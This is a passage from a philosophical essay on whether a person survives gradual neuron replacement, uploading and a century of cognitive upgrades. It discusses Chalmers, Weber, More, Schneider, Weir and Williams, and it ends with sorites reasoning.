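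Mogensen's proposal requires consciousness to have vague boundaries and to depend on activity across the whole brain, and he says that both assumptions are controversial. It is also hard to imagine how it could be indeterminate whether one is experiencing anything at all. But he only needs to show that someone who thinks consciousness is biological can consistently describe the series of replacements, and I think he does. So the case for persistence is strong but not conclusive.

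Another possibility is that no chip could duplicate a neuron. Wang argues for this by appealing to mortal computation, which is computation so tied to its hardware that it ends when the hardware does. How a neuron works depends partly on its chemistry, its metabolism, and the blood vessels and supporting cells around it. A chip might match its electrical signals for a while, but Wang doubts it could match the way the neuron regulates itself and decays over the years. He adds that if the finished artificial brain were conscious, its consciousness would belong to a new subject.

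Wang anticipates the objection that, by this reasoning, the ordinary turnover of material in the brain should be killing us too. He answers that the living brain absorbs such changes by repairing itself, whereas replacement from outside breaks up the system that does the repairing. The contrast is real, but he does not say how much outside replacement is too much, only that at some point the damage adds up to a break in identity. If he is right, Ana would be safer taking drugs that work with her brain's own growth than having implants.

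Chalmers's general principle is only that if something duplicates a conscious brain's organisation, it is conscious. The principle can hold even if such duplicates are impossible, but whether they are possible matters a lot to anyone about to have their neurons replaced.

### Dave's hundred months

Even if the patient is conscious after her neurons are replaced, she might be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of conscious states, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So preserving the brain's organisation may guarantee the same kinds of experience without guaranteeing that the same person has them, and Chalmers needs a separate argument about identity.

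Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that functions in the same way. After 100 months he has no biological brain left. The argument that he is still Dave has two premises:

1. In every month, the person at the end of the month is the person who was there at the start.
2. If that is true of every month, then the person after 100 months is Dave.
3. So the person after 100 months is Dave.

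The second premise just applies the transitivity of identity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion will therefore usually have to reject the first premise, unless they think identity can come in degrees or lack a definite answer, as some theories of vagueness allow.

It is hard to see how replacing 1 per cent of a person's brain could kill them. If it could, we could divide that 1 per cent into smaller and smaller replacements until we had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill. Neurons die in everyone's head, so we might all have died several times without knowing it. A critic could say instead that Dave dies gradually over the 100 months, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains may be gradually killing us too. Chalmers concludes that if we ordinarily survive for many years, we could also survive gradual uploading. This claim is modest enough that someone who agrees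 with Parfit that ordinary survival consists only of certain continuities can accept it without concluding that Dave keeps anything more than those.

Chalmers thinks the case is even stronger if Dave stays awake while surgeons replace all his neurons in a few hours. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his consciousness. If his consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream throughout, and a single stream belongs to a single person. Gustafsson, who thinks continuity of experience is what matters, should find this version attractive. An unbroken stream might be enough for survival, though it can't be necessary if people survive dreamless sleep.

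Philosophers disagree a good deal about personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey covered teletransportation but not uploading. For a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Of those with a biological view, 70 per cent said death.

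### Where critics say Dave ends

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks it conceivable that replacing certain neurons would quite suddenly switch the person off, according to *Downloading Hauskeller*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities about his paper on uploading. Most people want to avoid this conclusion. Hauskeller is arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses gradual replacement to argue that uploading preserves identity.

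Hauskeller's position is consistent. If a few neurons were essential to being Dave, the first premise would be false in the month when the surgeons replaced them. But he would have to explain why parts that do the same job can replace all the other neurons but not those. Until someone explains this, we have little reason to expect a switch.

The blogger prefers a slower ending, in which the old Dave shrinks while a new person grows inside the same head and acts like him. He compares this with covering his own portrait, one line of pixels at a time, with a portrait of his identical evil twin. Nobody could see the change, yet by the end it would be a picture of the twin. But the comparison starts with two people, and Dave has no twin. The chips have never belonged to anyone else, and they learned everything they do from Dave's neurons, so we would need some other reason to think that a second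 person was growing in his head.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about gradual as well as instant uploading. They argue that however long the process takes, there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the duplicate comes into existence. Chalmers replied that they had the wrong process in mind. Surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time, so he goes from 100 per cent biological to 99 per cent and so on, with no such moment. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, recounts the exchange and sympathises with their mistake, because "upload" normally means sending data from one machine to another.

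Corabi and Schneider also worry that instant uploading would require the person to jump from the brain to the computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement involves jumps too. A neuron and its replacement cannot occupy the same place, so each time a chip takes over, the neuron's function jumps about 10 to 100 microns. If jumps are fatal, gradual uploading is fatal too, and Corabi and Schneider could readily accept that.

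Animalism, whose best-known defender is Eric Olson, ties a person's survival to that of the human organism. Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that, on the standard version of this view, the brain is not essential to the organism's survival. Dave could therefore survive surgery that replaced only his brain and left the rest of him alive, but he would not survive scan-and-copy if it destroyed his whole body.

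Animalism therefore separates survival from consciousness. If Searle is right about silicon and Olson is right about persons, Dave could survive the hundred months as a living human animal with an artificial brain and no experiences, though this is not what he had hoped for from the operation. If the surgeons later moved the artificial brain into a robot and let the body die, Olson's view implies that Dave would die with the body, whatever memories the robot held.

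Some animalists give the brain a larger role, holding that an organism goes wherever the organ that sustains its characteristic capacities goes. For them, and for anyone who thinks survival requires a continuing brain, Dave's survival depends on whether the silicon object in month 100 is the same organ he started with.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Wiley and Koene argue that it is untenable to feel, as many people do, that Dave survives slow replacement but that scan-and-copy would kill him and make a replica. They compare both procedures with a third, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons sit beside the biological ones, learn their behaviour, and all take over together when somebody flips a master switch. They stipulate that all three procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

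Scan-and-copy and instant replacement then differ mainly in distance, since scan-and-copy builds the new brain across the room while instant replacement builds it a few microns away. No distance seems a plausible threshold between survival and death, and it is also hard to see why a brain built three metres away should contain less of Dave than an identical one built two metres away. The small jumps in gradual replacement add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres over a whole brain, so it would be odd if a few metres mattered.

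Wiley and Koene apply the same reasoning to speed. Replacement can happen at any speed from slow to instant, and they see no reason why replacing slightly more neurons per second should turn survival into death when the resulting brain is the same. They conclude that slow replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve the person or both fail to.

Chalmers speeds up Dave's operation too, from months to hours, minutes and finally seconds, and finds it hard to say why the last step to instant replacement should be different. But he thinks the pessimist has a good answer, which is that Dave's identity may be carried from the biological brain to the silicon one by the intermediate stages, in which a partly artificial Dave is functioning. Most people would similarly say that the ship of Theseus remains the same ship when its owners replace its planks over many years, but that a duplicate built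 from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers isn't sure the comparison applies to people, because the question about the ship may only be about how we use words. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before having his brain destroyed and copied.

Weber tries to explain why the intermediate stages should matter. If your garage replaces your car's parts over ten years, you still have your old car, but if the mechanics throw out all the parts in one afternoon and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Weber argues that a lasting object has to cause its own later states through its own parts. New parts need time to join the object, and enough established parts have to be working while they do.

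He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. Once the process is under way, 97 parts are established at any time if we replace one part per unit, 85 if we replace five, and 70 if we replace ten. If we replace all the parts at once, none are established. On this account, instant replacement destroys one organ and starts another, while slow replacement leaves Dave with a single organ that turns from flesh into silicon. Dave's psychological links would then run through one continuing organ, which may be enough to satisfy Gustafsson.

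Wiley and Koene say we should not believe in a connection between speed and identity that nobody could ever detect. Weber can reply that we already believe in one for cars and trees. But he doesn't say how long a new neuron takes to become established. He thinks this happens through active participation in the brain's work, and a neuron can do a lot of work in a minute. Replacement over an afternoon might be slow enough, in which case Dave needs far less than his hundred months.

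Goldwater distinguishes gradual uploading more sharply from scanning and sending. He says that slowly replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper is not a way of faxing it, because nobody else receives a fax. He sees gradual uploading as the same kind of change of parts, so even if Dave survived it, that would be no reason to think he could survive being scanned and sent. Goldwater thinks that only an abstract thing, such as a novel but not a painting, can survive transmission as information. His point is harder to apply when the artificial neurons rely on an outside computer, since part of Dave's mind would then depend on machinery outside his body.

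This dispute affects how much a city like Ana's gains by replacing neurons slowly. If Wiley and Koene are right, a city that scanned all its residents in one night and woke up the copies would preserve them as well as a city that replaced their neurons over a lifetime. If Weber is right, the city that scanned its residents would have killed a million people and made replicas of them. Neither view supports the claim that a city can preserve its residents by building artificial minds from scratch, because none of those minds started out as a resident.

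### Duplicates and upgrades

All of these arguments concern replacement parts that do exactly what the old parts did. After 100 months Dave has the memories, plans and sense of humour he would have had with his original neurons, and no test of his behaviour could reveal the operation. Ana could reasonably expect an upgrade from her clinic to change what she can do.

Dave loses some psychological links through ordinary forgetting but none through the operation, whereas Ana keeps about 0.6 per cent of hers. So Dave's case tests whether a person can survive a complete change of material while their psychology stays the same. Ana's upgrades change her psychology, and if they come from drugs or training, they might hardly change the material at all.

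We can think of a silicon upgrade as two operations. In the first, surgeons replace some of Ana's neurons with chips that do the same thing. In the second, they reprogram the chips to do something better, which is the enhancement Ana wants. Chalmers's arguments cover only the first operation.

The argument about Joe gives Ana little reassurance about consciousness. Joe's case was hard to believe because his experience faded while his functioning stayed the same. An upgrade that changes how Ana functions might also change her experience, and she might describe the change accurately. Suppose a chip plans for her so fast that she no longer experiences weighing the options and simply knows what to do. She could tell her friends so, and she might be delighted. If many upgrades did the same to other activities, she could end up with far greater abilities and much less conscious experience, without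 ever being wrong about what she experienced.

Chalmers discusses enhancement separately, in a few sentences near the end of *Mind Uploading*. He asks whether we would survive an enhancement that gave us a completely different cognitive architecture, and again thinks the answer is clearest when the change is gradual. If surgeons overhaul his mind piece by piece, and each new version has "reasonable psychological continuity with the previous stage", he finds it "reasonable to hold that the original person survives".

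This claim is weaker than the one about Dave, whose survival Chalmers calls very plausible. It depends on a condition about continuity, and he offers no new argument for it. The condition compares each stage only with the one before, so Ana's 95 per cent a year presumably meets it, and the 0.6 per cent at the end doesn't count against her. So when Chalmers says that Ana would survive, he is relying on the same overlapping chain of links that Parfit described, and the neuron replacements do not make that chain stronger.

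Ana also cannot use Wiley and Koene's defence against the charge that their argument is a sorites. They point out that everyone agrees that the two ends of a series of sand piles differ, since a mound is a heap and a single grain is not. The procedures in their series all produce the same brain, so a critic first has to show that the ends differ at all. The ends of Ana's series clearly differ in memory, character, aims and ability, but whether such a large difference makes her a different person is still unsettled.

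## Whether slow upgrades keep the same person

Aristotle thought that some improvements are too large to wish for a friend. In the *Ethics* he argues that a man who wishes good things for his friend's own sake needs the friend to "remain the man he was". A friend who became a god would be somebody else, so the man should not wish for this, even though it would seem to be the very best thing for his friend. He should wish him the greatest goods that a human being can have.

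Ana's upgrades eventually take her well beyond any human, so the same worry applies to her. But she changes over a century rather than in an instant, and many people feel that this should lessen the worry.

### A right to enhance oneself

Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, turns Aristotle's remark into an objection to the idea that people have a right to make themselves posthuman. He describes two experiments he thought scientists could already attempt. In the first, surgeons, who had already grafted fetal brain tissue into patients with Huntington's disease, would implant fetal neurons in a healthy adult's neocortex to try to make her cleverer. In the second, geneticists would alter the genes that control brain growth in a fertilised egg so that the child grew a much larger brain.

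If Aristotle's argument is right, an adult's consent does not make the surgery easier to defend than altering an egg, though it seems to. A patient who does not survive becoming posthuman has agreed only to her own death and the reuse of her body. The posthuman who wakes up is a new person who agreed to nothing, just like the child born from the egg.

Walker accepts that a person's right to enhance herself does not extend to changes she would not survive. The right covers a nose job, because she would still exist afterwards, but not turning into a bacterium, because she would be gone even if somebody built a very large bacterium out of all her molecules. We can see this without a theory of personal identity. It is harder to tell whether becoming posthuman is more like the nose job or the bacterium.

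Walker's main reply is gradualism, the view that a person can survive a radical change if it happens slowly enough. When we read Aristotle, we probably imagine the friend turning into a god all at once. If he instead grew slightly wiser every day for decades, and his acquaintances never noticed a difference from one day to the next, we would be less inclined to say that he had ceased to exist. Walker finds this no less plausible than a fertilised egg growing into an adult. He adds that if survival requires slow change, the worst consequence is a delay. People could not claim a right to become posthuman overnight, but they could claim a right to a long series of small interventions with the same result.

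Ana's series is of this kind, and it is easier to show that she has a right to it than that she survives it. The woman who signs the form for the upgrade in year 60 only has to be the woman who wakes up from it to have a right to it. She has about 5 per cent of the links that Ana started with, but the upgrade will preserve 95 per cent of the links she has now. So every upgrade could fall within somebody's right to enhance herself, even if Ana ceased to exist during the series.

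The right would not extend to the children in Ana's city, who start life with upgrades their parents chose. Walker thinks a parent's right to create whatever child they like is far more doubtful, and points to how people would react to parents who deliberately made their child blind.

### The comparison with growing up

Growing up has a lot in common with Ana's century. A child gains abilities she could not have imagined, forgets most of her early life and comes to want different things, and nobody can name the day the child ended. If we survive growing up, it is hard to argue that a psychological change must end a person just because it is large.

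The comparison with a fertilised egg is less useful. An egg has no memories, plans or character, so no chain of psychological links connects it to the adult. On Parfit's theory, none of us was ever a fertilised egg. People who think they were once an egg are probably thinking of the organism, as animalists do. But animalists don't need gradualism, because on their view the speed of a mental change makes no difference to survival.

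An infant is a better comparison, although it has much less character to lose than Ana has at thirty. Parents also know roughly what an infant will grow into, because they are adults themselves, whereas nobody in Ana's city has met anyone like the woman of year 100.

A critic might say that growing up develops what was already in the child, while technology imposes something from outside. Walker answers that a change is not good merely because it is natural. People already shape themselves by choosing their education, friends and politics, so the "inner principle" of human development could be our own decisions instead of a genetic programme. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that enhancement is wrong because it is artificial, but it does not show that anyone would survive enhancement, since people can freely choose things that kill them.

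Walker also questions whether slowness matters. He invents a human-like species, the Lamarkians, whose newborns look like ours. At two days old they turn overnight into what look like adults, with complete command of their language and culture, which is encoded in their DNA. The Lamarkians regard the baby and the adult as one individual, and Walker asks whether they would be wrong. He admits the example is bizarre, but caterpillars undergo a similar change.

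If the Lamarkians are right, slowness is not necessary for survival. It does not seem to be sufficient either, because if surgeons took forty years to turn you into a bacterium, you would still be gone at the end. So gradualism cannot be quite right. Survival more likely depends on what each change preserves, and slowness may help only because it gives a person time to fit the new abilities into the life she already has.

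### What an upgrade does to the links

Assuming that each upgrade removes 5 per cent of Ana's psychological links treats very different changes as equivalent. An upgrade might add a capacity, replace a way of thinking or alter what she values.

Suppose Ana's upgrades only add traits, such as echolocation one year and perfect pitch another. If each year's upgrade adds as many traits as she had at the start, then after a hundred years her original ten thousand traits make up about 1 per cent of her. In the original version of the story, the old Ana also ends up as a tiny part of the new one, but here she keeps all her original traits.

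The transhumanist philosopher Max More says that if he liked everything about himself, the ideal future would preserve all his present characteristics as a small part of somebody much grander. He worked out his view in a 1995 doctoral dissertation, and Strategic Philosophy's *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014) reproduces the relevant chapter.

But adding an ability usually changes other things about a person too. More points out that people tend to want to do what they are good at, so a new ability can change someone's desires and eventually her plans. He also suggests several tests of how central a trait is to a person, including how many of her other traits depend on it, how many areas of her life it affects, and whether it prevails when it conflicts with something else. A trait can fail these tests without disappearing. At thirty, Ana settles most hard questions by talking them over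 with her sister. In year 80 she still enjoys the conversations, but they no longer decide anything, because she has worked out the answer before her sister finishes the first sentence.

Upgrades that replace a way of thinking are harder to assess, and they are the main subject of Susan Schneider's challenge to transhumanism. In *Future Minds* (2008), she argues that a radical enhancement may not enhance *you*, because some of a thing's properties are essential to it. An espresso machine is still the same machine when it is off, but not after it melts. If an upgrade removes one of your essential properties, somebody else will enjoy the sharper mind, and choosing the upgrade amounts to suicide.

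Transhumanists usually say that a person is a psychological pattern. Schneider replies that they must then say which changes the pattern can survive. Erasing all of someone's childhood memories would presumably destroy it, and repairing ageing cells would not. But she is unsure about giving a law student a working-memory chip, adding a new sense such as echolocation, or erasing memories of a bad relationship. She even raises doubts about deleting a few bad chess habits. Becoming superintelligent may well involve unclear cases like these. She suggests that changes that mimic how the brain naturally changes should be safe, but that becoming posthuman would take more unusual changes.

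Parfit's theory gives an answer in most of these cases. The law student survives if she wakes up with at least half of the links she went to sleep with, and one chip is unlikely to remove more than half. On this theory, Ana may survive the loss of any single trait, as long as she does not lose too many at once. But Schneider could fairly reply that the threshold of half is arbitrary, and that someone deciding whether to risk her life would want a better reason.

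Changes to values probably matter most. More complains that Parfit says little about how much each kind of psychological link counts, and tries to rank them. He ranks memories lowest. If you woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories of the war but were still timid and bored by politics, you would not be Churchill. More thinks he would still be himself if he lost all his memories but kept enough of everything else. Ordinary beliefs rank only slightly higher. Values and the long-term projects people build on them rank highest, because they explain most of what someone does over the years.

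He also discounts traits that are only a means to something else. In one example, a computer analyst leaves the CIA to lobby Congress about schools. His hours, clothes and conversation change. But he took both jobs because he fears that his ideal of American society is being corrupted, so he has changed less than his friends might think.

If More is right, counting all links equally overstates what Ana loses from most cognitive upgrades. A better memory might make hundreds of her old study habits pointless without changing anything she cares about. On his view, an upgrade that made her care slightly less about other people might break far fewer links but leave her less like her earlier self than the memory upgrade would.

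### Changing towards an ideal

More also argues that concern for your future need not shrink as the links disappear. He asks you to compare two versions of yourself several decades from now, each with 40 per cent of your present attributes after weighting. One has shed the traits you dislike and developed many of the abilities and habits you hoped for. The other has lost much of your good nature, let your abilities decay and acquired qualities that make you shudder now. You would probably make bigger sacrifices today for the better version, yet both are equally connected to you, and More insists that the unpleasant one is just as much you.

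How much we care about a future self depends on more than the number of psychological links between us. Max More thinks it is reasonable to care a great deal about a distant future self if she is closer to your ideal, if you value your life as a whole, or if changing yourself is one of your projects.

The philosopher Susan Wolf says that our lives go better if we care about whole persons. A writer who regarded the person who will finish her book in ten years as a stranger would get little satisfaction from starting it. Parfit objected that an attitude can have good effects and still be irrational. If you had to endure a weekly ordeal and could schedule it for Tuesdays, you would be better off not caring about future Tuesdays, but your indifference would still be irrational.

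More's reply is that pain feels the same on a Tuesday as on any other day, and a person who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays ignores this. Someone who cares about her weakly connected future self ignores nothing, because she can accept all the facts about the links and still care. This is a good reply, but it shows only that Ana may care about the woman of year 100. It gives her no reason to care if she doesn't.

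The appeal to ideals has a problem when change is slow, because a person's ideals can change too. Suppose Ana at thirty wants to become wiser and more patient with her family. The upgrade in year 40 makes her more interested in discovery and slightly less interested in people, and she chooses the upgrade in year 41 to suit those new interests. Each upgrade can then bring her closer to the ideal she has at the time while taking her further from the one she began with. More mentions a related case from Parfit, in which a liberal young nobleman arranges to give his land to the peasants even if he later becomes a conservative. Ana might want to bind her later selves similarly.

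More can answer that some people value the process of transforming themselves without knowing where it leads. But a person who values only the process will be satisfied with almost any outcome she regards as growth at the time. More himself does not go quite that far, as he would like to keep all but a few of his present characteristics. He also doubts that it makes sense to value an extremely long life as a whole, and suggests caring about a stretch as long as the longest lives we now know. Ana will be 130 at the end of the series, slightly older than anyone has ever been.

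### Which traits people are reluctant to change

More's ranking relies on examples like Churchill, so it helps to check whether other people rank the traits the same way. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people see as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental traits, such as concentration.

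Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the nineteen traits that researchers asked people to rate. People rated reflexes the least fundamental, followed by rote memory and wakefulness. Mathematical ability and concentration were also in the lower half. Motivation, mood and self-confidence were near the top, and empathy and kindness were rated the most fundamental. Memory for events in one's own life came sixth from the bottom, which conflicts with Locke's view but agrees with More's. People most often cited authenticity as their reason for not wanting to take a pill.

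These ratings suggest that people in a series like Ana's might buy better memory and concentration first and refuse for a long time to change their kindness. But advertising could weaken this resistance. When Riis and colleagues wrote advertisements describing a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones.

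This effect is also a reason not to treat the reluctance as evidence about survival, because whether someone survives taking a drug cannot depend on the slogan used to sell it. The participants were also reporting what they would take, and a person can refuse a pill to keep her sense of humour without believing that the pill would end her existence. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they were willing to take it.

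Direct questions about identity have a different problem, which is that people can understand "identity" in two senses. Wilson, in *Enhancement and Identity*, distinguishes numerical identity from narrative identity, a person's idea of who she is. He says the distinction is clear in philosophy but most people blur it, partly because our memories contribute both to our self-image and to our sense of having existed all along. So when Ana's friends say that she is "not the same person", they may not mean that she has died. Surveys can show what people care about and which upgrades they would buy, but even if everyone agreed that Ana had survived, that would not show that she had.

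### The story of a life

Wilson cites the philosopher David DeGrazia for the view that changes in a person's self-concept do not affect whether she survives. On this view, Ana could come to see herself as a completely different sort of person and still be numerically the same one. Her narrative identity would matter to her for other reasons.

According to Turner and Schneider's *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd hold that psychological connectedness is necessary but not sufficient for personal identity. They think a person must also have a story about herself that orders her life and picks out its most important events. Someone has to tell this story, whereas the psychological links Parfit describes form whether or not anyone pays attention to them.

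This could help Ana, because a story can make sense of a great deal of change. If she can explain in year 60 that she gave up music because a new sense made other things more absorbing, and that she had hoped for something like this, then losing her interest in music is part of her life story. Someone who woke up with the same change and no idea where it came from could not tell such a story, even with just as many links to the day before. The narrative view therefore gives a reason to prefer slow upgrades, because they leave time for each change to become part of the story before the next one arrives.

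But by year 100 she might remember so little of year 0 that she has to look it up. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, such as pictures taken throughout the day by a small camera worn around the neck and arranged into a story by software. These records can recover memories she would otherwise have lost, and so strengthen her psychological links. On the narrative view they might also weaken her identity, because a story written by a device is a biography instead of an autobiography. Turner and Schneider leave open whether this matters, since a person might adopt the device's account as her own.

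It is also unclear what makes a story good enough. People often tell false and flattering stories about themselves. The woman of year 100 might sincerely describe the century as steady progress towards what she always wanted, although Ana at thirty would have been appalled by it. If any sincere story is enough, surviving is too easy, but if the story has to be accurate, her survival again depends largely on what she kept and what she lost.

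### Weir's dilemma

All these views concern what would have to be true for Ana to survive. Weir argues that transhumanists have a problem even before they choose among them, because their reason for wanting to survive as posthumans conflicts with their reason for thinking they can.

In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman tells a present-day reader how marvellous life has become and signs off as "Your Possible Future Self". The letter appeals to the reader's concern for herself. She is supposed to want this life because it could be hers, and to fear death because it would take that life away. According to Weir, this concern makes sense only on the non-reductive view, that survival involves the further fact Parfit rejects.

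But transhumanists explain how a person could survive so much change by relying on Parfit's own reductive view, that survival is nothing more than continuity. The Transhumanist FAQ, for example, says it is widely accepted that you survive as long as certain information patterns, such as your memories and values, are conserved and your earlier stages help to cause your later ones. Weir agrees with Parfit that if this is all survival is, it does not deserve the importance we give it, because nothing so important could depend on a partly arbitrary decision about how much continuity to require.

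Transhumanists cannot consistently hold both views. They can keep the reductive view and explain why survival still matters, or adopt the non-reductive view and explain why they expect to survive. They could also stop relying on personal survival. Weir thinks that each response either fails or leads to a much less radical programme.

Ernest Sosa argues by analogy that survival still matters on the reductive view. Someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for square faces or six-sided solids might learn that a cube just is a solid with six square faces. She should then start caring about those solids rather than stop caring about cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that survival consists of continuity should start caring about continuity. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably lose interest in it after learning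 that it is ordinary violet quartz.

Which example fits depends on why we valued survival in the first place. Weir thinks we valued it as something deeper than continuity, like the magic in the amethyst, while More thinks we never did. More points out that when biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, nobody concluded that we were not really alive. He accepts the reductive view, has spent hundreds of hours thinking about it, and says he values his continued existence as much as ever. Weir says he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a replica that was not really him. Both men are probably sincere, and it is hard to see how either could show that the other is mistaken.

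Mark Johnston agrees with Parfit that identity does not matter in a few bizarre cases, such as when one person divides into two, but says we should not generalise from them to ordinary life. Weir replies that transhumanists cannot use this defence because they are proposing the bizarre cases. This reply is strong against people who want to make several uploads of themselves. It is weaker against Ana, who never divides and whose life in any one year is not especially strange. But the century as a whole is strange, and by the end of it continuity is low enough for Weir's worry about arbitrary decisions to apply.

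Transhumanists could instead adopt the non-reductive view. It makes survival deeply important and sets no limit in principle on how much a person could change, since the further fact might persist through anything. But it is hard to know whether it would persist. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement might help, but Weir thinks it contains a bad inference. You could probably survive having 1 per cent of your brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable injuries, but it does not follow that you could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego.

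Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the neurons they replace. But Weir says this matters only if preserving function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove. Weir is right that surviving an early replacement does not guarantee surviving a later one. Still, the Lego patient stops thinking, so we can see what goes wrong, and nothing like that happens with the circuits. Someone who believes in a further fact has to allow that it could vanish without any such sign.

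For that reason, Weir doubts that even a superintelligent AI could tell us which enhancements are safe. It would need evidence about the further fact, which more computing power does not provide. He concludes that someone who holds the non-reductive view should stick to moderate enhancements, which are less likely to accidentally replace her with a different person.

That advice does not help Ana much, because all her upgrades are moderate and their risks add up. If each upgrade had a 1 per cent chance of ending her and starting somebody else, she would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the century, and nobody would know in which year she had been replaced. The 1 per cent figure is arbitrary, and drugs that act on a continuing brain may carry no more risk than ordinary life. But on this view, a slow series of upgrades can be risky even if each one seems safe.

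Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about radical brain enhancement. They want regulators to require that customers hear about the dispute over personal identity, much as many American medical centres require patients to see a counsellor before genetic testing. Ana's clinic would have to explain the whole series of upgrades before she began, because it would have very little to warn her about if it described only one year's upgrade at a time.

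The remaining option is to stop caring whether the posthuman is oneself. Bostrom has said we might be satisfied if some parts of us survived and flourished, even if we no longer counted as the same person. Weir thinks few people would find this attractive. He adds that those who do value continuity should want as much of it as possible, and so should choose upgrades that change them as little as possible.

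That last step needs more argument. An upgrade that adds an ability and leaves everything else unchanged keeps all the old links, however radical the new ability is. And someone who cares mainly about an unbroken chain can accept any amount of change if it comes slowly enough.

Ana is not Weir's main target, but his dilemma applies to her if, at thirty, she is looking forward to being the woman of year 100. She may never have thought that far ahead, though. She might take the first upgrade because she wants a better memory next year, when she will still have 95 per cent of her links, and even Parfit would say that she has good reason to care about the woman she will be then. She can reason the same way each year, so she could take all hundred upgrades for sensible reasons and become posthuman without ever having wanted to.

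## How sorites reasoning works and where it can fail

A dieter may not care about the difference one chocolate makes to her weight. The same is true of every chocolate in the box, so she can eat them all. Ana can similarly reach year 100 by finding a good reason for each upgrade, without ever deciding to become posthuman. The dieter example comes from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* uses it to show how common such reasoning is. The paradox probably began with Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap.

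### The form of the argument

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The conclusion is absurd, but every step looks correct, and the only logic involved is inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q".

A sorites argument needs a series of cases in which each differs very little from the next. The word in question must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not apply at the other. The argument also needs the tolerance premise, that a small enough change never alters whether the word applies. The premise gets its name from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who called such words tolerant.

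For the word "human", the argument runs:

1. The woman of year 0 is human.
2. If the woman of any year is human, so is the woman one upgrade later.
3. So the woman of year 100 is human.

We can replace "is human" with "is Ana" in the argument. This version can also rely on the transitivity of identity instead of the tolerance premise, as Chalmers's argument about Dave does. But we still need a reason to accept that the woman in each year is the same person as the woman in the year before. If our only reason is that each change is too small to end a person's existence, we are still relying on tolerance. A better reason would be Parfit's theory, on which a person survives small changes because most of the psychological links remain.

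The argument also runs backwards. Suppose the upgrades continue until year 300, by which time nobody would call the woman human. If she isn't human, then neither is the woman one upgrade earlier, who hardly differs from her. If we repeat this step 300 times, we conclude that Ana was not human at thirty. Each backward step is equivalent to a forward one, since "if this year's woman is human, so is next year's" means the same as "if next year's woman isn't human, neither is this year's". Anyone who accepts the tolerance premise therefore has equally good steps for concluding that everyone in the series is human and that nobody is.

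With "is Ana", the forward argument has a more secure starting point than the backward one. Nobody denies that the woman of year 0 is Ana, but the backward argument has to assume that the woman of year 100 is not Ana, which many people would deny. This advantage comes from what we already believe about the two ends. If every small step is correct, it follows only that both ends get the same answer. If someone is sure, for other reasons, that a woman with about sixty of Ana's ten thousand links is not Ana, they can infer that at least one step is wrong.

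### Williams's two stories

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes one operation in two ways. In the first, a machine transfers the memories and character of each of two men, A and B, into the other's brain. Afterwards, an experimenter will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. Before the operation, he asks each man to choose, selfishly, which body should get which treatment.

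Suppose A wants the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures the person in B's body. That person remembers being A and making the choice, and he complains that this is not what he chose. It seems that A and B have swapped bodies, and that a sensible person would want the money to go wherever his memories go.

In the second story, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, that you will have forgotten everything else too, and that you will have false memories of someone else's life. None of this would comfort you. You would probably be more frightened than before, because he is going to derange your mind as well as torture you.

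Williams divides the second story into six cases, each of which ends with the torture of the person in A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes too.
3. He also acquires false memories, which fit nobody's life.
4. His new memories and character fit those of a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and the process leaves B unchanged.
6. B receives A's memories and character in return.

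A has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and it is hard to see where in the list that reason could disappear. The last two cases differ only in what happens to B. But the last case is the operation from the first story, in which it seemed that A would leave his body along with his memories.

Williams chose pain because it depends so little on a person's character or beliefs. If you are terrified of heights and learn that you will be on a mountain tomorrow, it helps to hear that someone will cure your fear first. But changing your character or beliefs beforehand would not make torture much less unpleasant.

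He did not decide between the two stories, and it disturbed him that he could not say which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on Williams's claim that imagining the operation from the inside supports the view that we go where our bodies go, while imagining it from the outside supports the view that we go where our psychology goes. People could disagree about Ana in the same way. Her friends, comparing the woman of year 100 with Ana's old letters, might think Ana was gone. Ana at thirty, imagining a painful operation in year 100, might still expect to feel it.

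### Parfit's three spectra

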